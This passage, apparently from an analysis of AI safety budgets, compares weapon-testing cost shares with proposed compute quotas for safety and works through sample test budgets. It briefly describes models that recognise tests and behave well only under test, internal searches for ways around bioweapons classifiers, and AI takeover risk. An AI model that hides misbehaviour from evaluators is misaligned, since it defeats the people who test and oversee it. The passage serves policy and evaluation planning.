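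| DOT&E, 76 programs | Operational testing only | Acquisition cost | 0.654% | $65 million |
| A thorough outside audit | One year's fee | Nothing, since it is a price | 0.05% | $5 million |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The largest amount is 420 times the smallest. Only the two RAND figures count the same work and divide it by the same kind of total, and they differ by a factor of 1.4. That reflects a real difference between the seven aircraft and seven guided weapons that RAND studied, though it may not hold for aircraft and guided weapons in general.

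The aircraft figure is 32 times the operational-testing figure, but different definitions could explain the whole gap. If producing an aircraft costs five times as much as developing it, 0.654 percent of acquisition cost is 3.9 percent of development cost, or $392 million for the AI developer. That is a fairer equivalent than $65 million because an AI developer has hardly any production cost, since copying a finished model is almost free. The rest of the gap could be due to DOT&E counting only operational tests.

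Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of compute, so it implies $420 million of the developer's $7 billion compute budget. The table's $600 million assumes that safety also takes 6 percent of staff and other costs. If safety took 25 percent of those costs, the total would be $1,170 million. But the 6 percent includes research on making models behave better, which counts as building. If only half of the safety work were assurance, the $1,170 million would fall to $585 million. Weapon programs may well spend a larger share on testing than AI developers do, but Anthropic's figure isn't enough to show it.

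The audit fee is small because it pays only for a check on the developer's own tests. It is one part of an assurance budget and doesn't indicate how large that budget should be.

### Why weapon benchmarks don't transfer directly

Even a well-defined assurance share for weapons describes a different kind of product from an AI model. Most of the differences are reasons for more assurance than the benchmark suggests, but the one that is easiest to calculate is a reason for less.

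Training compute can raise a developer's R&D budget without a proportional rise in the cost of testing. If a developer with a $10 billion R&D budget doubles the $7 billion it spends on compute, the budget rises to $17 billion, and the aircraft share of 21 percent rises from $2.1 billion to $3.6 billion. The cost of testing would not rise by the same 70 percent, because although a more capable model needs longer tests, a laboratory trial or an auditor's interviews cost the same however many chips trained the model. Applying the aircraft share only to the $3 billion of other costs gives $630 million, less than a third of the original $2.1 billion.

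An AI developer needs a larger assurance budget when its model has more users. An air force flies a few hundred copies of a fighter, while millions of people may use the same AI model. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of ten million and holds 100 million conversations a day. The advice would appear about ten times a day, but a tester would need about 30 million attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. At one cent each, those attempts would cost $300,000, not including the cost of judging the answers.

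However, the budget shouldn't grow in proportion to the number of users. If each $50 million of assurance halves the remaining risk, the marginal rule implies that a tenfold increase in the potential loss adds $166 million to the best budget, whatever the budget was before. Copying also makes some tests cheaper, because a tester can run a thousand copies of a model without losing any, whereas a missile test usually destroys the missile.

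Frequent updates also raise the cost. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the surrounding software, and users change their behavior. They suggest occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and continuous automated checks. If a full evaluation costs $20 million and a repeat after each update costs $5 million, a model updated eleven times in a year costs $75 million to evaluate. RAND's averages exclude follow-on tests, so they omit most of this kind of work. But a developer can correct a model on its own servers much more cheaply than an air force can refit its aircraft, which reduces the loss from some faults.

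Harm to outsiders is another reason to spend more on assurance, though it bears more on what society should want than on what a developer will choose. The Pentagon pays for its weapon tests and loses the aircraft and crews if the tests miss something, whereas much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people who never bought it. Developers also have strong financial reasons to hurry. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and notes that frontier developers will have to earn a profit on that investment.

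Unlike an aircraft wing, some AI models can recognize a test and behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks but recognizes 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would see the misbehavior in only 0.1 percent of attempts, and would need about 3,000 attempts instead of 300 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the model recognized every test, no number of attempts would be enough. The ability to recognize tests therefore justifies a larger assurance budget at first, but beyond some point the money should go to more realistic tests, to monitoring models in use or to studying how they work internally.

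### Testing without a specification

Weapon testers check a design against written requirements, but nobody has agreed on a complete list of what a general-purpose AI model should and shouldn't do. The developer therefore has to pay people to work out what to test for, which raises the cost of assurance.

Wojton and colleagues describe a related statistical problem. Testers of ordinary weapons choose a limited set of conditions, such as speeds and altitudes, and assume that the system will perform similarly in the conditions between them. This can save a lot of money. A contractor's chief engineer estimated that a statistically designed vibration test had saved $15 million on the F-35 fighter.

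The assumption may fail for AI. Wojton and colleagues give the example of a driving system that learns to recognize the edge of a road by the rise in the ground beside it. The system could pass any number of tests on roads with a sidewalk or a bank, then fail on a road without one. Testers first have to run exploratory experiments to find out how the system makes decisions, and in 2019 they had no technique for telling how much exploration was enough.

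For that reason, Wojton and colleagues rated progress in determining how much testing is enough as "minimal" for AI and autonomous systems. They gave cybersecurity the same rating and rated software-intensive systems "moderate".

The January 2026 assessment by Brundage and colleagues uses a different scale. They say current practice peaks at the lowest of their four audit levels, and they consider the top two not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Outsiders can now test real frontier models, an advance on 2019, when defense testers were still holding workshops and preparing a course on the subject. But an auditor at the lowest level still relies heavily on what the company provides. Neither assessment includes a method for calculating how many tests a model needs.

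Of these corrections, only the one for training compute uses a number that a developer could take from its accounts. Multiplying a weapon benchmark by guesses for the others would produce a precise figure with very little evidence to support it.

### Proposals for a fixed share

Some people would rather set a minimum share by agreement or by law. The best-known proposal is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. In Gan's summary, safety and ethical use should receive at least a third of AI R&D spending. The press release, reproduced in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, refers instead to at least a third of the "budgets" of technology companies and public funders, for "assessing and mitigating risks". For the imaginary developer, a third of R&D spending is $3.3 billion,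 while a third of R&D and customer compute together is $5 billion. Both versions cover much more than assurance.

More recent proposals usually set shares of compute.

| Proposal | Share for safety | Divided by | Amount for the imaginary developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third | AI R&D budget | $3.3 billion |
| Lifland and colleagues | At least 25%, for example | All compute | $3.0 billion |
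| ptd | 25%, rising later | Compute | $1.75 billion of R&D compute, or $3.0 billion of all compute |
| Dean and Larsen's example | 11% for non-capability research | All compute | $1.3 billion |

The second proposal comes from the AI Futures Project. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the government could require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. The imaginary developer would have to cut its compute spending on capability research from about $6.6 billion to $600 million. The rule is mainly meant to slow AI development, so the 25 percent is not an estimate of how much safety research is worth buying.

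Dean and Larsen instead consider limiting capability research. In one of their examples, it falls from 64 to 19 percent of all compute, while non-capability research and classifiers that detect misuse each rise from 4 to 11 percent. Most of the rest goes to customers. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think that is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over.

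The third proposal shows how easily a benchmark borrowed from another field can mislead. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) takes its 25 percent from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. But containment buildings and backup cooling systems are part of the plant, so most of that money probably goes to building rather than assurance. The proposal also applies the percentage to compute, whereas the nuclear figure is a share of the cost of a power station.

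The starting point for ptd's rule comes from a separate comparison with the Chernobyl disaster. The post puts the damage from the worst AI attack so far at $3 billion to $6 billion and the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion. At the time of the attack, the strongest public model scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score for AI models. The post assumes that danger doubles with every five ECI points, so a rise from 169 to 205 is 7.2 doublings, or about a 150-fold increase. That would turn a $4.7 billion attack into one as costly as Chernobyl. The author admits that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified. The argument for the rule is mainly practical, because companies might accept a modest commitment and it would set a precedent for stronger ones.

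### Arguments for a fixed share

A minimum share of the budget keeps managers from cutting safety work to make up for delays elsewhere. Weapon programs often cut tests late in development, after overruns had already happened. A rule that binds every developer would also keep companies from gaining an advantage by doing less safety work.

Uncertainty about the benefits of safety research may be only a modest obstacle to setting a budget for it. Gan compares a regulator who has to choose constant shares before knowing how well safety research works with one who already knows. In his model, the uninformed regulator does almost as well, as long as safety research doesn't also speed up capabilities. This result depends on the range of possibilities he tested, and he compares constant shares only with each other. In the same model, a plan that spends more on safety early reduces the risk further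 than any constant share with the same cost to customers.

Compute is also easier to audit than most inputs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research requires audited compute records, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips. This would include rules that don't mention compute, such as one that delays a company's own use of its new models. If he is right, the cost of keeping the records is not a reason to prefer some other rule.

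### The relabeling problem

The most obvious way to meet a minimum share is to relabel existing research as safety. The imaginary developer uses 6 percent of its research compute for safety and 94 percent for capabilities. If it relabels a fifth of its capability research as safety, its safety share rises to 24.8 percent without changing any experiments. The relabeling might be defensible, since work on following instructions or avoiding errors can serve both purposes.

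In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition that would be hard for companies to evade. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape the limit. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capability research would be simple and robust, but would leave no room for safety work. They accept that no definition can perfectly identify which activities speed up AI.

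A strict definition of safety research suits a cap on capability research better than a minimum for safety. Research that serves both purposes would not count toward the minimum, so a company would have less reason to do it, even though some of the most useful safety work may be of this kind.

Lifland and colleagues would require the company to publish all the code and results from the compute it claims as safety research, with limited exceptions, rather than have auditors decide what counts. A company that relabeled its best capability research as safety research would then be giving it to competitors.

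This would discourage a company from relabeling valuable work, but it wouldn't stop the company from filling the quota with pointless experiments. Outsiders could notice if the published work was worthless, but someone would need the power to reject it. The rule would also need exceptions for important safety findings that nobody should publish, such as a reliable way around a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. A company could ask for similar secrecy for work it simply wanted to keep to itself.

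### Whether developers could use the money well

Raising safety spending from $600 million to $3.3 billion would increase it more than fivefold. If 30 percent of the new total went to people who cost $500,000 each, the developer would need about 2,000 of them. Qualified people may be hard to find. For outside audits alone, Brundage and colleagues say one of the most urgent challenges is adding auditors quickly without lowering their quality. The developer could recruit from other fields and move its own capability researchers to safety work, but training them would take time. Safety research also often needs less compute than training models does, so a rule about how much compute to spend on it could lead the developer to choose projects for the number of chips they use.

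Supporters can reply that past budgets partly caused the shortage of projects. Researchers have little reason to design a large experiment that nobody will pay for. AI agents can now do a growing share of research, and repeated tests on long tasks can use a great deal of compute. A developer could also pay universities and independent laboratories to do some of the work.

Phasing in the share would give everyone time to prepare, but in Gan's model, safety research does the most good early. A sensible compromise would be to spend early on training people, building test facilities and designing experiments, and to increase compute when projects are ready to use it.

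### Requiring results

A company can spend a third of its budget on safety and still skip a test that would catch a serious fault. The Ariane 5, 737 MAX and CrowdStrike failures all involved cheap tests that a well-funded organization had not run. Some proposals therefore regulate what a developer achieves or how much risk it creates, rather than how much it spends.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal based on results. In February 2026, the company gave itself until January 1, 2027 to build an internal method of finding ways around its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September against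 its biological-weapons classifiers. The goal didn't specify an amount of money, so finding a cheaper method would count as success. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and an outside regulator would need its own way of checking.

The think tank IFP proposes that experts identify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources to customers, new applications or safety research. This avoids paying for safety work before it is needed, but the people and methods have to be in place when a company crosses a threshold, so some of the spending must come earlier.

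Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule would cap the level of risk, as judged by independent assessors. Their example is a limit of 1 percent existential risk a month, which would allow a cumulative risk of about 11 percent over a year. A cap would give developers a reason to adopt safer methods even if these were less efficient. But nobody can measure such a risk with much accuracy. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments are subjective, which would make the rule more vulnerable than a compute share to an incompetent or malicious government.

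A target for results is better than a minimum share of spending when a test can show whether the developer has met it, as with attacks on a classifier. A minimum share is easier to defend when no such test exists, or when the aim is to slow development. A developer can't work out which tests to buy from either a minimum share or a maximum risk, so it still needs another way to plan its assurance budget.

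### Building up the cost of the tests

A developer can start by listing the tests it needs, then multiply the quantity of each by its price. Suppose the imaginary developer releases four major models and 20 smaller updates a year. The quantities below are invented, and so are the rates for staff, red-teaming and checks on updates. The other prices are in line with the published costs of audits and evaluations.

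| Item | Quantity | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | 200 people | $500,000 | $100.0 million |
| Tests with week-long agent tasks | 10 for each major model | $2.4 million | $96.0 million |
| Checks on smaller updates | 20 | $1 million | $20.0 million |
| New question sets | 10 | $2.9 million | $29.0 million |
| Laboratory trials with novices | 2 | $1.9 million | $3.8 million |
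| Red-teaming | 40,000 hours | $150 | $6.0 million |
| Outside audit | 1 year | $5 million | $5.0 million |
| Allowance for failed and repeated tests | 25% | | $65.0 million |
| Total | | | $324.8 million |

The allowance covers the canceled and repeated tests that such estimates often leave out. The total is 3.2 percent of the R&D budget, excluding the cost of running safeguards. A 20 percent monitoring overhead on the $5 billion of customer compute would cost about three times as much as all the tests. The developer should record monitoring separately, so that a change in its cost doesn't look like a change in the amount of testing.

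The $325 million testing total is less than a sixth of what 21 percent of the whole R&D budget would be, mostly because that budget includes training compute. A more suitable comparison excludes training compute but keeps the compute for tests. That leaves R&D costs of about $3.1 billion, of which testing is about 10 percent. RAND's shares of 15 and 21 percent would give roughly $470 million and $660 million.

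That difference is a reason to look for missing tests. The list has no trial of a complete product with ordinary users, for example, and no test of the AI agents that work inside the company. The developer should add those tests if it needs them, but if nobody can name a useful test that is missing, it shouldn't raise the budget just to match aircraft from the 1990s. In later years, a better benchmark would be the developer's own spending on earlier models, along with a record of the faults that testing missed.

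### Testing the last dollar

Finally, the developer has to decide whether the next test is worth its price. Suppose a serious fault would cost the developer $500 million and society as a whole $2.5 billion, after allowing for the cost of repairs. The expected benefit of another test is the loss multiplied by the chance that the test exposes a fault everything else missed and the developer acts on the result.

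| Possible addition | Cost | Chance of preventing the loss | Expected benefit to the developer | Expected benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second outside audit | $5 million | 2% | $10 million | $50 million |
| Another test with week-long tasks | $2.4 million | 1% | $5 million | $25 million |
| Another laboratory trial | $1.9 million | 0.2% | $1 million | $5 million |
| Ten more question sets | $29 million | 3% | $15 million | $75 million |

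The developer would buy the first two, for $7.4 million. Society would want it to buy the other two as well, for another $30.9 million. If a test delays a release, the cost of the test includes the lost profit.

A developer can improve on guessed probabilities by recording which test first exposed each fault and what that test cost. Ten tests that find nothing new are weaker evidence for stopping than they may seem, because if each had a 25 percent chance of finding something, all ten would find nothing about 6 percent of the time. The developer can also train known faults into a copy of a model and count how many the testers find. If they find 14 out of 20, they are probably also missing some faults that nobody planted.

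The developer can also estimate how many faults remain by having two teams search the same model separately. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 15 are probably about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. This works only if the teams search independently and all the faults are about equally easy to find. Teams that use the same methods will tend to find the same faults, which makes the estimate too low. Both teams could also miss a fault if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, so the developer should treat the five as a minimum.
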